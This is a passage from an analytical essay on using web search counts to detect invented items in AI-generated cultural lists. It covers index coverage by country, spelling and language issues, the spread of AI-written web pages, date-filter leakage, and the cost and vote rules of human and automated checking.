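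Names can also change from one district to the next. Seth, Ahuja and colleagues (2024) collected culturally important items from people in 18 Indian states for *DOSA*. They noticed that the names of things varied considerably within large states, such as Karnataka and Uttar Pradesh. If a language model gives the name used in one district, a search for it will miss pages that use the other names.

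Extra words in the query can also exclude relevant pages. Banku is a Ghanaian food that *CuRe* (Rege, Nie and colleagues, 2025) describes as a type of dumpling. Image generators given only its name produced a picture of a bank. Adding "Ghana" produced a man, and adding "dumpling" finally produced food. In a search, though, "banku dumpling" would miss any Ghanaian recipe that doesn't call banku a dumpling. Seth and colleagues make a similar point about dosa, a crisp food from southern India. Wikipedia compared it to a crêpe, but the people who make it would not. Queries that include such descriptions may miss the pages written by people who know the dish best.

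### Countries that search engines cover less

A page can also use exactly the right name and still be missing from the search engine's index. Vaughan and Thelwall cite a 1999 survey in which the search engine AltaVista covered 82% of a sample of Finnish websites but only 36% of Egyptian ones. If two websites describe a dish, and the engine covers each independently at these rates, it would miss both about 3% of the time in Finland and 41% in Egypt.

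In their own study of the cause, they generated random web addresses, kept 521 working commercial sites from the United States, China, Taiwan and Singapore, and had a program count the pages on each. They compared these counts with the number of pages that Google, AltaVista and AllTheWeb had indexed. All three engines covered American sites much better than the others.

Language did not explain the gap, since the Singaporean sites in the study were all in English. Sites with more links pointing to them were more likely to be covered, because search engines find new sites by following links. American sites were older and had attracted more links. Vaughan and Thelwall concluded that the engines had not deliberately favoured the United States. Vaughan and Zhang (2007), in *Equal representation by search engines?*, found the same American advantage in a larger sample of 1,664 sites, which included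 those of universities, governments and other organisations.

There seem to be no newer audits that compare countries this way. A 2016 review by van den Bosch and colleagues still cited the 2004 study on national bias. Search engines have changed so much that the old percentages are a poor guide to Google today. The mechanism is more likely to still apply, because a village website with no links pointing to it is still hard to discover.

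Using a web archive instead of a search engine wouldn't necessarily help. Thelwall and Vaughan examined the Internet Archive, which tries to preserve the whole web without judging what is worth saving, and found large differences between countries there too.

### How many such items are there?

Stepanyan and colleagues added to the lists from Wikidata and Gemini by asking people in nine countries to contribute foods, clothing, and holidays and festivals. The countries were Brazil, Germany, Ghana, India, Indonesia, Japan, Mexico, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. The contributors supplied roughly 200 items per subject that the team had not already covered. The paper's wording could mean 200 per subject across all nine countries (about 600 items in total) or 200 per subject for each country (about 5,400).

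Real items remained after the Wikidata search and ten rounds of requests to Gemini. But Stepanyan and colleagues do not report popularity scores for the contributed items, so we don't know how many the filter would have flagged.

World Wide Dishes comes closer to giving a percentage. Magomere and colleagues collected dishes from volunteers through an online form in April and May 2024, then looked for them in WorldCuisines. They found no match for 462 of the 765 dishes, or 60%. Elsewhere they report that at least 415 dishes, or 54%, are absent from comparable datasets.

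These percentages don't show how many real dishes would get low search scores. A dish can be missing from WorldCuisines and still have a Wikipedia article, or have no article and still appear in thousands of online recipes. The matching also had trouble with spellings and accents, so some "missing" dishes may have been present under another name. The project also sought out little-documented dishes, which makes the percentage of missing dishes higher than it would be for a random selection.

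However, the volunteers needed internet access and answered only in English or French. Magomere and colleagues made the form work on slow mobile connections, and about 62% of contributors used a phone. But people who had no connection or spoke neither language could take part only if someone else filled in the form for them. These people's dishes are probably the hardest to find on the web.

To build DOSA, Seth and colleagues first asked people to name five things that were important to their state's culture and reasonably well known there, which produced 267 items. Other participants then played a guessing game with those items and afterwards suggested 348 more. In Assam, the first stage produced 11 items and the second 56. The participants said that many of the original items were already popular in India, and the language models in the study recognised far fewer of the later ones. DOSA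 doesn't report how many of its items lack a web page.

So people tend to name famous things first, as language models may also do, and more than half of DOSA came from asking again.

### What this does to a poorly documented region

In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 items on a list were invented, and 80 of the invented items and 20% of the real ones got low scores. Suppose that list covers a well-documented region, and that on a similar list for a poorly documented region, 60% of the real items get low scores. This 60% is an assumption and is not taken from World Wide Dishes, which happens to report the same number.

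| If every low-scoring item is flagged | Well documented | Poorly documented |
|---|---|---|
| Items flagged | 260 | 620 |
| Invented items among them | 80 (31%) | 80 (13%) |
| Real items among them | 180 of 900 | 540 of 900 |
| Checks for each invented item found | 3.3 | 7.8 |
| Invented share of the unflagged items | 3% | 5% |

In the poorly documented region, a low score is very weak evidence that an item is invented. Of the items the filter selects, 13% are invented, compared with 10% of items chosen at random.

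Under triage, checkers would have to look at 620 items from the region with less written about it to find 80 invented items, compared with 260 from the other region. Deletion would remove 540 of the less-covered region's 900 real items, or 60%, compared with 20% in the other region. The less-covered region's shortened list would also be less accurate, because 20 invented items would remain among 380 entries instead of 740.

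SCALE's rule, by contrast, always flags the lowest-scoring 30% of items. Each region would get 300 checks, so poor documentation would lead mostly to missed errors, with no extra work for the checkers. The poorly documented region has 620 low-scoring items, and only 300 of them would be checked. If their scores don't separate them any further, the checkers would see only about 39 of the 100 invented items, compared with about 81 in the well-documented region. About 9% of the unchecked items in the poorly documented region would be invented, compared with about 3% in the other.

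### Can better searches fix this?

There seem to be no published tests of better queries on lists like these, but we can get some idea of what each remedy could achieve from how the search tools work.

Kannen and colleagues searched from within the country using the "gl" setting. According to Google's *Method*, a reference page for its search API, this setting boosts results from the chosen country but can't add pages missing from the index.

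The stricter setting excludes pages from other countries. Google decides where a page comes from by the ending of its address and the location of its server, so a blog by a cook in Accra would probably not count as Ghanaian if it had a ".com" address and a server in Virginia.

Country limits also work badly for things that several countries share. *The Human Labour of Data Work* (2025), another account of World Wide Dishes, reports that 101 of the 765 dishes belong to more than one region. For example, people in both Kenya and Tanzania eat *maharagwe ya nazi*, kidney beans in coconut milk. Limiting the search to Kenya would remove the Tanzanian recipes and make a common dish look rare.

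Searching in the local language should help wherever people mostly write about their food in their own language, but someone has to choose the language. SCALE uses one for each country, such as Hindi for India and Zulu for South Africa. A Hindi query would be little use for a game from Kerala, where most people speak Malayalam, and a Zulu query would be little use for a beer whose makers speak Northern Sotho. Stepanyan and colleagues acknowledge that using one language per country doesn't capture the diversity of places like India and Nigeria.

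Google's API can also restrict results to pages in one language, but only if that language is on its list. The list includes Icelandic and Estonian, but seven of SCALE's 20 languages are missing: Akan, Amharic, Armenian, Farsi, Hindi, Thai and Zulu. A program can still search for a name in Hindi script, but it can't use this setting to exclude pages in other languages that share the script, such as Marathi.

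The name also has to be correct in the local script. In *Beyond Specialization* (2025), a test of programs that transliterate Indian languages, the first answer was right for about 36% to 54% of Bengali words, depending on the model. Newer models may do better. Native speakers would make fewer mistakes, but someone who can write the name of an Ethiopian dish in Amharic can usually also say whether the dish exists. Paying that person to prepare 300 queries might cost about as much as having them check the whole list.

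**Adding up the spellings.** Google's API has a setting called "orTerms" that finds pages with any one of several terms, but search engines handled such queries unreliably in earlier tests. For rare items, it is safer for a program to search for each spelling separately, collect the page addresses and count each address once. The API returns at most 100 results per query, but most items in the tail should have fewer.

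Trying more spellings of each name would correct many of the low scores caused by variable vowels. It wouldn't find a completely different name used in the next district unless somebody supplied that name. It would also give invented names more chances to match something by accident, so their scores would rise a little too.

**Ranking within each country.** SCALE already did this, and it is probably the most useful of the four remedies. If someone combined the two imaginary lists above and flagged the 600 lowest-scoring of the 2,000 items, about 423 of the flagged items would come from the poorly documented region, including 368 real ones. Ranking the lists separately and flagging 300 items from each would reduce the number of real items flagged from that region to 261. It would also slightly increase the total number of invented items found, from about 109 to about 120.

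Ranking each country separately still leaves differences in popularity within a country. An Indian list may include both a game from northern Kerala and a festival like Karwa Chauth, which Bollywood films have made famous. Ranking by state would be fairer, but the game would still be ranked against things known all over Kerala. Smaller areas would also mean shorter lists, more ties at zero, and a need for checkers from the right area who could recognise the lowest-ranked items.

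If all four remedies together cut the share of the poorly documented region's real items that score low from 60% to 40%, without raising the score of any invented item, invented items would still make up only 18% of the flagged items, up from 13%. Most of the real items that still scored low would be ones nobody has written about, and no change to the query can distinguish those from inventions.

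## Which false items get high scores?

A false item gets a high popularity score when its name appears on many web pages. Those pages may be about a real thing that doesn't belong in the list, something unrelated, or, increasingly, the invented item itself.

### Real things in the wrong list

SCALE's guidelines use the Eiffel Tower, listed as an Italian landmark, as an example of an error. If Gemini had made that error, no annotator would have seen it, because the tower's popularity would have put it near the top of the Italian list. Gemini probably wouldn't misplace the Eiffel Tower. It's more likely to list a festival under a neighbouring country, but that festival can also be famous enough to escape checking.

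The exclusion lists that Stepanyan and colleagues gave Gemini may have made this problem worse. The list for Italy contained only Italian landmarks from Wikidata, so Gemini had to leave out famous correct answers but could still wrongly name famous landmarks in other countries, such as France.

The filter will catch some misplaced items, but only because they are obscure. Suppose that in the earlier list of 300 dishes with 30 bad ones, the lowest-scoring 90 include 80% of the invented dishes and 20% of the misplaced ones. If half of the bad dishes are misplaced, the filter catches 15 of the 30. If 25 of them are misplaced, it catches nine, the same number you would expect to find by checking 90 dishes at random.

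Adding the country to the query would not lower the Eiffel Tower's score much, since many travel pages mention both the tower and Italy. KnowItAll's searches for names in context are better suited to such errors.

### Names made of common words

Crawford (2008), in *One, Two, Some, Many*, made up two people, Britney Crenshaw and Florence Casaba, and looked for them on three search engines.

| Reported results | Britney Crenshaw | Florence Casaba |
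|---|---|---|
| Google, separate words | 116,000 | 3,880 |
| Yahoo, separate words | 139,000 | 8,990 |
| Live Search, separate words | 81,000 | 909,000 |
| Google, exact phrase | 13 | 0 |
| Yahoo, exact phrase | 15 | 0 |
| Live Search, exact phrase | 5 | 0 |

The counts for separate words are useless as evidence that either person exists, and they conflict on which name is more common. Live Search had added results for related terms, apparently including "canary", to Florence's total, and without them it reported 3,350. Google would display only 604 of Britney's results and 877 of Florence's, so Crawford could open more pages for Florence even though her estimated total was one-thirtieth of Britney's.

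Putting the names in quotation marks fixed nearly all of this. Most of Britney's 13 remaining pages on Google seemed to be video pages whose tags included the two words side by side. One of Yahoo's results was an ESPN page that misspelled the name of Brittney Crenshaw, a college basketball player. Counts this low would put both names in the tail of most lists, where a checker would see them.

An exact-phrase search works less well when the invented name already belongs to something else, as "Hurricane Season" and "Freedom Park" do. Quotation marks also barely narrow a search for a one-word name, because there is no word order to preserve. If a model invented a dish called "Van", the count would include pages about vans. The method should therefore work better for festivals and books, which tend to have long names, than for dishes.

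Quotation marks don't make the engine's estimate reliable either. Crawford reports 672,000 results for the sprinter Usain Bolt's name searched as two separate words and 702,000 for the exact phrase, even though every page with the phrase must also contain both words.

Crawford expected the number of search results for "Florence Casaba" to rise above zero soon after the article went online, since the article itself contains the phrase. Other invented names have since appeared on far more pages.

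### Hot springs, a disease and a software package

In July 2025, the website Tasmania Tours published an AI-generated article recommending Weldborough Hot Springs, in the forests of north-east Tasmania. According to Euronews (2026), Weldborough has never had hot springs, but the article listed them among its seven best hot-spring experiences for 2026. The Independent's *Tourists flock to fake hot springs created by AI* reports that the article praised the water's "therapeutic minerals" and included AI-generated pictures.

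Most of the visitors learned this from Kristy Probert, who owns the hotel in Weldborough. *AI on Australian travel company website sends tourists to nonexistent hot springs*, a CNN report (Ralphs, 2026), says that people began asking Probert about the springs in September. Soon the hotel was getting about five calls a day, and at least two or three people were turning up to look for the springs. Probert offered free beer to anyone who found them. The local river is so cold that the prospectors who work in it wear wetsuits. In January 2026, the tour company's owner told Australia's national broadcaster that "our AI has messed up completely", and the article is no longer online.

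None of these reports gives a result count. An exact-phrase search should have found nothing before July 2025 and at least one page after that. Since January 2026 it should also have found the stories by CNN, Euronews and The Independent, and the copies on other news sites. The debunking has probably raised the count far more than the original article did. Search volume may have risen too, if tourists looked up the springs before setting off. The same problem affects Isabel Allende's *Tidewater Dreams*, because so many news stories about the summer reading list mention it. Anyone who read one of these stories would know that the item was invented, but a result count includes them like any other page.

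In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, planted a fictional disease. The researcher's team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed) about "bixonimania", an eye condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that by April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot was calling it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini was explaining its cause. The preprints were full of clues that the disease was fake, including a lead author whose name means "lying loser" and a statement in at least one of them that the whole paper is made up.

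In the Scientific American interview *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says so few mentions had seemed unlikely to reach the models. A peer-reviewed paper then cited the work and described bixonimania as an emerging condition, which Osmanovic Thunström believes made chatbots more likely to treat the condition as real. The journal retracted that paper in March 2026.

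Four documents about bixonimania were enough to mislead chatbots, but a popularity filter would still have given it a low score, since an item with four pages would be in the tail of most lists. The later publicity raised that score. Bixonimania now has a Wikipedia article, so it has page views as well as search results, and it probably has a Wikidata entry too. A program that only checked whether an entry existed would accept the disease, while one that also checked the description would detect that it is fake.

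Invented things can also spread without journalists or hoaxers. In Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop*, the search consultant Lily Ray describes asking Perplexity, an AI search engine, for industry news in 2025. It reported a "Perspective" update to Google's ranking system that September, but no such update took place. Both of Perplexity's sources were AI-generated posts on marketing agencies' blogs, and the story had spread to several other websites. Ray's working theory is that automated sites copy one another's inventions until they look well documented.

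Ray tested this in January 2026 by posting an AI-generated article about another update that never happened. Google's AI summaries repeated the claim within 24 hours, with Ray's site as the only source. Ray deleted the article after other sites began to cover it. This is one person's experience in an industry that publishes an unusual amount of automated text, so village festivals may attract much less copying.

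The best-documented case of copying is that of a software package called "react-codeshift". In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced the name to 17 October 2025, when somebody added 47 AI-written instruction files for coding agents to a public project on GitHub, a code-sharing site. At least two of the files contained instructions to run react-codeshift, which did not exist. The name combines those of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. By mid-January 2026, it appeared in 237 projects. Most were direct copies of the original project, though one contained a Japanese translation.

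The npm registry correctly showed no package with this name until Eriksen registered it on 14 January 2026 to keep attackers from taking it. The package then existed, although it did nothing. Aikido, the security company where Eriksen works, describes an earlier case in which a researcher registered another invented name, "huggingface-cli". That package had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and Alibaba had copied its installation command into one of its own projects.

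Such registrations are uncommon. Churilov followed 2,282 package names that models had invented and found that people registered 25 of them, or 1.1%, within about six months. At least one of the 25 contained malware. A list of 104 of the names was accidentally public for most of that time, but people registered only one of those, about the same rate. This comparison could have detected only a large effect. Registering a package is free and takes minutes, so the rate may be lower for other kinds of item. Nobody can add hot springs to a town to match an article, though a restaurant could easily put an invented dish on its menu.

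### How much of the web do models write?

*Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (He, Govindan and Madhyastha, 2025) searched Bing for the titles of 2,000 articles from WikiHow, a site of how-to guides. The top 20 results for each title together led to 17,036 websites, of which 10,232 had at least 15 pages of analysable prose. The paper classed 1,019 of these, just under 10%, as mainly AI-written. They did not rank significantly lower than the others, which suggests that Bing was not pushing them down.

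Newer figures are higher. The table includes two larger studies, *DeGenTWeb* (He, Govindan and colleagues, 2026) and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026).

| Sample | Date | What the study counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing results, 2,000 how-to searches | 2025 | Sites mainly written by AI | 10% |
| Bing results, 10,000 how-to searches | February–August 2025 | Sites mainly written by AI | 13.6% |
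| Common Crawl | January–July 2026 | Sites mainly written by AI | 20.9% |
| Common Crawl | August 2026 | Pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text | 24% |

The studies in the first two rows used different training data and filters, so the difference between 10% and 13.6% doesn't show growth. The Common Crawl figures are better evidence of a trend. The share in *DeGenTWeb* was 2.0% in late 2022, and Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share in their data has been rising by about eight percentage points a year since January 2025. He, Govindan and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because the inexpensive detector they used misses text from the newest models. At least one of the top 20 results was on a mainly AI-written site in about two-thirds of their searches.

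AI text is most common on the kind of site that is likely to mention an obscure item. Visokay and colleagues sorted websites by how many other sites link to them and how important those sites are. They found AI text on 11.6% of pages on the best-connected sites, such as those of the European Union and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% of pages on the least-connected ones, which include small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the pages that AI search engines cite, found a similar pattern. Of the 6,258 web domains in its sample, 28% had at least one cited page that a detector classed as AI-generated, but the top 25 domains accounted for only 2.9% of such pages.

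AI-written pages can be accurate. If a café owner has a chatbot describe a real soup, the resulting page makes the search method less likely to flag that soup as invented. Nobody seems to have measured how many AI-written pages mention invented dishes or festivals, so these studies show how much opportunity there is for copying without showing how much damage it has done.

### What this does to the filter over time

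Each AI-written page about a festival that doesn't exist weakens the web argument for the filter, which was that nobody writes about such festivals. The first row of the table repeats the earlier example of 1,000 items, 100 of them invented, and the other rows show what might happen as models write more of the web. All percentages in the first two columns are assumptions.

| Invented items with low scores | Real items with low scores | Invented items caught | Invented share of flagged items | Invented share of the rest |
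|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 80 | 31% | 3% |
| 60% | 20% | 60 | 25% | 5% |
| 60% | 15% | 60 | 31% | 5% |
| 40% | 15% | 40 | 23% | 7% |

In the third row, AI-written pages have raised the scores of some real items and some invented ones. The people checking the flagged items would still reject 31% of them, as in the first row, and would have no reason to think anything had changed. But the number of invented items that nobody checks would have doubled from 20 to 40.

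The invented names that gain web pages are also unlikely to be a random selection. If a model tends to produce the same name whenever someone asks for Tasmanian hot springs, that name is more likely than others to appear both on a travel blog and in the next researcher's list. Churilov found 104 package names that all five models invented, so some inventions recur even across companies. Publishing a dataset can also put invented names on the web. If SCALE's unchecked 70% contains some and Google indexes a public copy, a later search may find them there.

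### Searching only older pages

Limiting the search to pages from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would, in principle, exclude nearly all of this, since Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI text was rare until then. Weldborough Hot Springs, bixonimania and react-codeshift all appeared in 2024 or later, so no older pages should mention them. The date limit wouldn't help with the Eiffel Tower in Italy or with names made of common words. Crawford's 116,000 results, for example, date from 2008.

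Search engines' date filters often let newer material through. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested them on forecasting questions whose answers were already known. Google's "before:" filter returned at least one page with major information from after the cutoff date for 71% of 393 questions, and DuckDuckGo's date filter did so for 81% of 389. At least one page gave away the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

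One cause of leakage is that people update old pages. If a travel site published a guide to Tasmanian hot springs in 2019 and added Weldborough in 2025, the page could still count as one from 2019. Another is that old articles often display links to new ones, so a news story from 2020 might carry a headline about the fake springs. The dates in a page's metadata can also be wrong. Leakage was worst for cut-offs in 2021 and 2022, probably because older pages have had more time to change. A popularity filter would need a cut-off close to those years. Pages about dishes may change less often than pages about the news topics in forecasting questions. But when most items in the tail have only a handful of pages, one or two leaked pages can move an item past dozens of others.

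*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) treats the search engine's date filter as only the first of four defences. The second is a language model that reads the results and discards those containing later information. A model could also read and filter the results for a list of dishes, but this would take more work than reading a number from the first page of results.

*Temporal Leakage* recommends using frozen, time-stamped copies of the web instead of filtering today's web by date. A Common Crawl snapshot from 2022 can't contain text that someone added in 2025. It also includes pages that have since disappeared, which a date filter can't recover. But the snapshot's coverage is incomplete, so more real items would get a count of zero.

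Any early cut-off also lowers the scores of real items that are new. A footballer who turned professional in 2024 or a festival that started in 2023 would have no pages from before the cut-off. If 10% of the 900 real items in the example were that recent, 90 of them would score zero, almost as many as there are invented items on the list. The problem should be small for historical events and most landmarks, and large for sportspeople.

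An early cut-off would also lower the scores of old things that were documented only recently. Some of the dishes that volunteers described for World Wide Dishes in 2024 may have had no web page before then, and the cut-off would discard the pages people wrote to fill such gaps.

A compromise would be to count each name twice, once in a snapshot from 2022 and once in a current one.

| | Few pages now | Many pages now |
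|---|---|---|
| **Few pages in 2022** | Obscure or invented | New, newly documented, or invented and then copied |
| **Many pages in 2022** | Probably real, though some pages have gone | An established name, which may still be misplaced |

A filter that uses only current counts would skip the top right-hand group, which by now probably includes Weldborough Hot Springs and bixonimania. Sending that group to checkers as well would catch some of these inventions, but the checkers would also have to look up every new festival and footballer on the list. There seem to be no published tests of this approach.

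## How does the filter compare with human and automated checking?

A popularity score is an indirect check on an item. The direct checks are asking people from the culture, or having a language model search the web and read the results. No study seems to have run all three on the same list, so the comparison has to draw on separate studies, most of which checked facts or pictures instead of dishes and festivals.

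### What people cost

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had a professional annotation company check 1,913 claims from language models' answers to Japanese questions. Three annotators judged each claim against up to ten web pages, for a total of about $7.50 per claim. At that price, checking all 60,900 of SCALE's candidates would cost about $457,000, and checking only the bottom 30% about $137,000.

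SCALE's annotators only had to answer a short question, which takes much less work than reading ten pages. The online experiment that Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran in the United States for *Catch Me if You Search* may be a better guide to the cost. They paid each participant $3 to rate nine short answers, or about 33 cents per answer. At that rate, having three people check each item would cost $1 per item, or about $61,000 for the full list. Stepanyan and colleagues say they paid their annotators fairly but don't publish the rates.

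Even at $1, a human check costs 200 times as much as a half-cent Google search.

### What people know

Annotators from a country seem to agree about what belongs there, but the published figures overstate their agreement. Kannen and colleagues showed AI-generated pictures of famous dishes, landmarks and clothes to three raters from the relevant country and asked whether each was something one might see there. They could answer "yes", "maybe" or "no". Majority agreement ranged from 95% in Nigeria to 100% in India.

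Majority agreement here means that at least two of the three raters gave the same answer. With three possible answers, raters choosing at random would reach a majority 78% of the time. They would reach one 96% of the time if each independently said "yes" to 80% of the pictures, "maybe" to 15% and "no" to 5%, without looking at them. Raters agreed much less on how well a picture matched its description. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 in France to 0.58 in India, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

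The majority answer was "no" for at most 3.7% of the pictures from any country. Most of the pictures may have been fine, since the items were famous. But raters also had to justify each "no" in writing, which gave those in a hurry a reason to choose another answer. SCALE's annotators had to give a reason only for "unsure", so an annotator who had never heard of a festival could save time by guessing.

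If an item's name is plausible, a checker will naturally guess that the item is real. Jung and Gonen's raters found many made-up names about as plausible as rare real ones. In the online experiment, participants who saw no search results rated the accuracy of slightly wrong answers at 3.66 out of 5 on average, not far below the 3.98 they gave correct answers.

People may also find it easier to judge whether something is present than whether it belongs. *Crossroads of Continents* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2024) used an OpenAI model to list cultural objects in AI-generated pictures of 67 countries. Human annotators checked a sample of 100 pictures and judged that over 90% of the listed objects were present but only 60–70% were culturally relevant. The first figure measures whether the objects are visible in the picture, not whether they exist in the world. The second is closer to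 SCALE's question about belonging, and it suggests that misplaced items can be common even when invented ones are rare.

Outsiders would be poor substitutes for local annotators. In another part of the same study, 14 people from various backgrounds tried to identify where pictures were set. They named the right country 22% of the time and the right region, such as Western Asia, 48% of the time. Two AI models named the right region for 56% and 78% of the pictures.

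### How to count the votes

SCALE keeps an item if at least one of its three annotators says "yes". If each annotator independently says "yes" to an item with probability *p*, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)³, and the chance that at least two do is 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

| Chance that one annotator says "yes" | At least one "yes" in three | At least two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
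| 5% | 14% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 27% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 49% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 88% | 50% | 13% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 97% | 73% |

If each annotator wrongly accepts an invented item 10% of the time, SCALE's rule accepts 27% of invented items and a majority rule accepts 3%. But if only 20% of annotators know a real regional soup, and the rest reject it, SCALE's rule accepts the soup 49% of the time and a majority rule only 10%. No rule can distinguish the real soup from invented ones if annotators accept both equally often.

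Stepanyan and colleagues chose the lenient rule to keep regional items, reasoning that a split vote may reflect variation within a country rather than an annotator's mistake.

In the earlier example of 1,000 items, the filter flagged 260, of which 80 were invented and 180 were real. Suppose annotators wrongly accept invented items 10% of the time, and that 90% of annotators recognise half of the real items while 20% recognise the other half.

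| What happens to the 260 flagged items | Real items left, of 900 | Invented items left, of 100 | Invented share of the final list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Keep if one of three says "yes" | 854 | 42 | 4.7% |
| Keep if two of three say "yes" | 817 | 22 | 2.7% |
| Delete all of them | 720 | 20 | 2.7% |

Compared with a majority vote, the lenient rule keeps 37 more real items but also about 19 more invented ones. This may suit a project that records neglected cultures better than a chatbot that recommends festivals to tourists. Deleting every item with a low score produces a list no purer than a majority vote does, and loses 97 more real items.

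Real votes are unlikely to be independent. If all three annotators live in the capital, they will tend to know the same things and accept the same plausible invented names. If they always agree, both rules keep the soup 20% of the time and accept 10% of invented items, so the second and third annotators add nothing. But if the annotators come from three different regions and each knows only the dishes of their own, SCALE's rule would keep every real dish from those regions, while a majority rule would reject them all. The lenient rule therefore makes most sense when the annotators come from different places. Stepanyan and colleagues say they tried to account for regional diversity when choosing annotators, but they don't say where in each country the annotators lived.

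Niwa and colleagues also let one annotator outvote two others if only that one had found evidence. Annotators labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and had to record the page and passage behind a verdict. One "supported" label therefore overrode two "not enough information" labels, but if "supported" and "refuted" conflicted, the majority decided. Two more people later relabelled 50 of the claims using the recorded passages, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of them.

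Requiring a web page to support a lone "yes" would stop most guesses in SCALE, but it would also exclude the undocumented dishes that the lenient rule is supposed to protect. Asking the annotator to name a town where people eat the dish might be a good compromise.

### Do search results help people?

Nahar and colleagues tested whether search results help people recognise false answers from language models. Their 560 participants rated the accuracy of answers to everyday questions, such as what happens if you swallow gum. The answers were correct, slightly wrong (that swallowed gum often blocks the intestines) or badly wrong (that it wraps around your organs and makes you laugh). One group saw only the answers, another also saw three Google results, and a third ran a Google search for each question.

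| Average accuracy rating, from 1 to 5 | Correct answers | Slightly wrong | Badly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Three results supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Participant's own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Both kinds of search result made people trust the false answers less. Only people's own searches made them trust the correct answers more, although both sets of results were about equally relevant and accurate. This suggests that annotators should search for themselves, because they also need to confirm which soups are real. But the improvement was small, and even people who searched rated slightly wrong answers above 3 out of 5.

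These were also good conditions for searching. About 91% of the results in both groups contained a correct answer, whereas a search for an obscure festival may find nothing relevant. Results can also mislead people, and Nahar and colleagues cite a 2024 study in *Nature* in which searching online to evaluate misinformation sometimes made people more likely to believe it. An annotator who searched for Weldborough Hot Springs in late 2025 might have found only the article in which they were invented.

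### Models that read search results

SAFE, which Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024, was an early automated checker of this kind. It splits a long answer into single facts, rewrites each to make sense on its own, runs several Google searches and has a language model decide whether the results support the fact.

Maginative's *Google DeepMind's New Research Shows LLMs Can Outperform Humans in Fact-Checking* reports that SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 facts, at less than a twentieth of their cost. SAFE was right in 76 of 100 sampled disagreements. If that sample was typical, the annotators were wrong about at least 21% of all the facts. The researchers called SAFE's performance "superhuman", but the AI researcher Gary Marcus, quoted in VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, replied that the word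 might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker. His objection also applies to SCALE, because the value of its human check depends on how carefully the annotators worked.

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) retested SAFE on 786 facts from biographies. Three people with full internet access judged each fact. The table also includes FActScore, an older checker that reads one Wikipedia page, and BAFE, Zhao and colleagues' own checker.

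| Checker | Agreement with people | Cost per biography | Time per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

BAFE checks Wikipedia first and runs one Google search for each fact that Wikipedia doesn't support. It did better than SAFE with fewer searches. Zhao and colleagues attribute this partly to the duplicate and distracting results that SAFE's extra searches returned.

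Biographies in another of their experiments contained about 60 facts each. If these had a similar number, SAFE cost about 0.8 cents per fact and BAFE about 0.1 cents, so a simple automated reader costs about as much as SCALE's half-cent search. BAFE would cost more on SCALE's list, because most of the items have no Wikipedia page and would need a Google search. A newer model that plans its own searches would cost more still.

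### Checking whether things exist

The tests closest to SCALE's problem come from GPTKB, a series of databases that researchers build entirely from a language model's answers. They ask the model for facts about one person, then for facts about everything named in the answer, and so on for millions of steps. As in SCALE, some of the resulting names may belong to things that don't exist.

For the first version, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They sampled 1,000 names, searched the web for each and gave the top five results to Meta's Llama 3.1, which judged from those results alone whether the named thing existed. Llama verified 74% of the names, found another 9% plausible and could not verify the remaining 17%. The invented items included numbered series such as "Agent 71" and "Agent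 72".

The share of names that Llama could verify fell to about 70% at the tenth step from the starting point, but only a little over 20% of the names at that step were in Wikidata. So more than half of the names missing from Wikidata could be verified on the web. A checker that reads web pages can therefore confirm many items that a database lookup would reject.

Better models invented fewer names. Of about the first 20,000 names from each model, the web check verified 80% of GPT-4o-mini's, 95% of Llama 3.1's and 98% of GPT-4o's. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025), which used GPT-4.1, compared an automated check of 1,000 statements with a manual check of 100. The share rated true was almost the same (75.5% automated, 75% manual), but the share rated false was 19.5% in the automated check and 14% in the manual one. The two checks could still disagree about individual statements, and with only 100 manual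 checks, the gap in false statements could be due to chance.

Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski built GPTKB 2.0 with the newer GPT-5.1 (*Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, 2026). This time, a model did its own web searches before judging each item.

| | Verifiable | Plausible | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human check, 200 items | 96% | 2% | 2% |
| Model with web search, 1,000 items | 92.3% | 6.7% | 1% |
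| Human check, items missing from Wikidata | 90.5% | 4.9% | 4.6% |

The last row is the most relevant to SCALE, whose exclusion list also removed items in Wikidata. People couldn't verify 9.5% of the items in this row, close to the 10% invented share assumed in the earlier examples. But an unverifiable item isn't necessarily invented. SCALE's prompt was also more likely to lead to invented items, because it asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, for exactly 30 new items each time. GPTKB 2.0's prompt told the model to return an empty list if it didn't know the subject.

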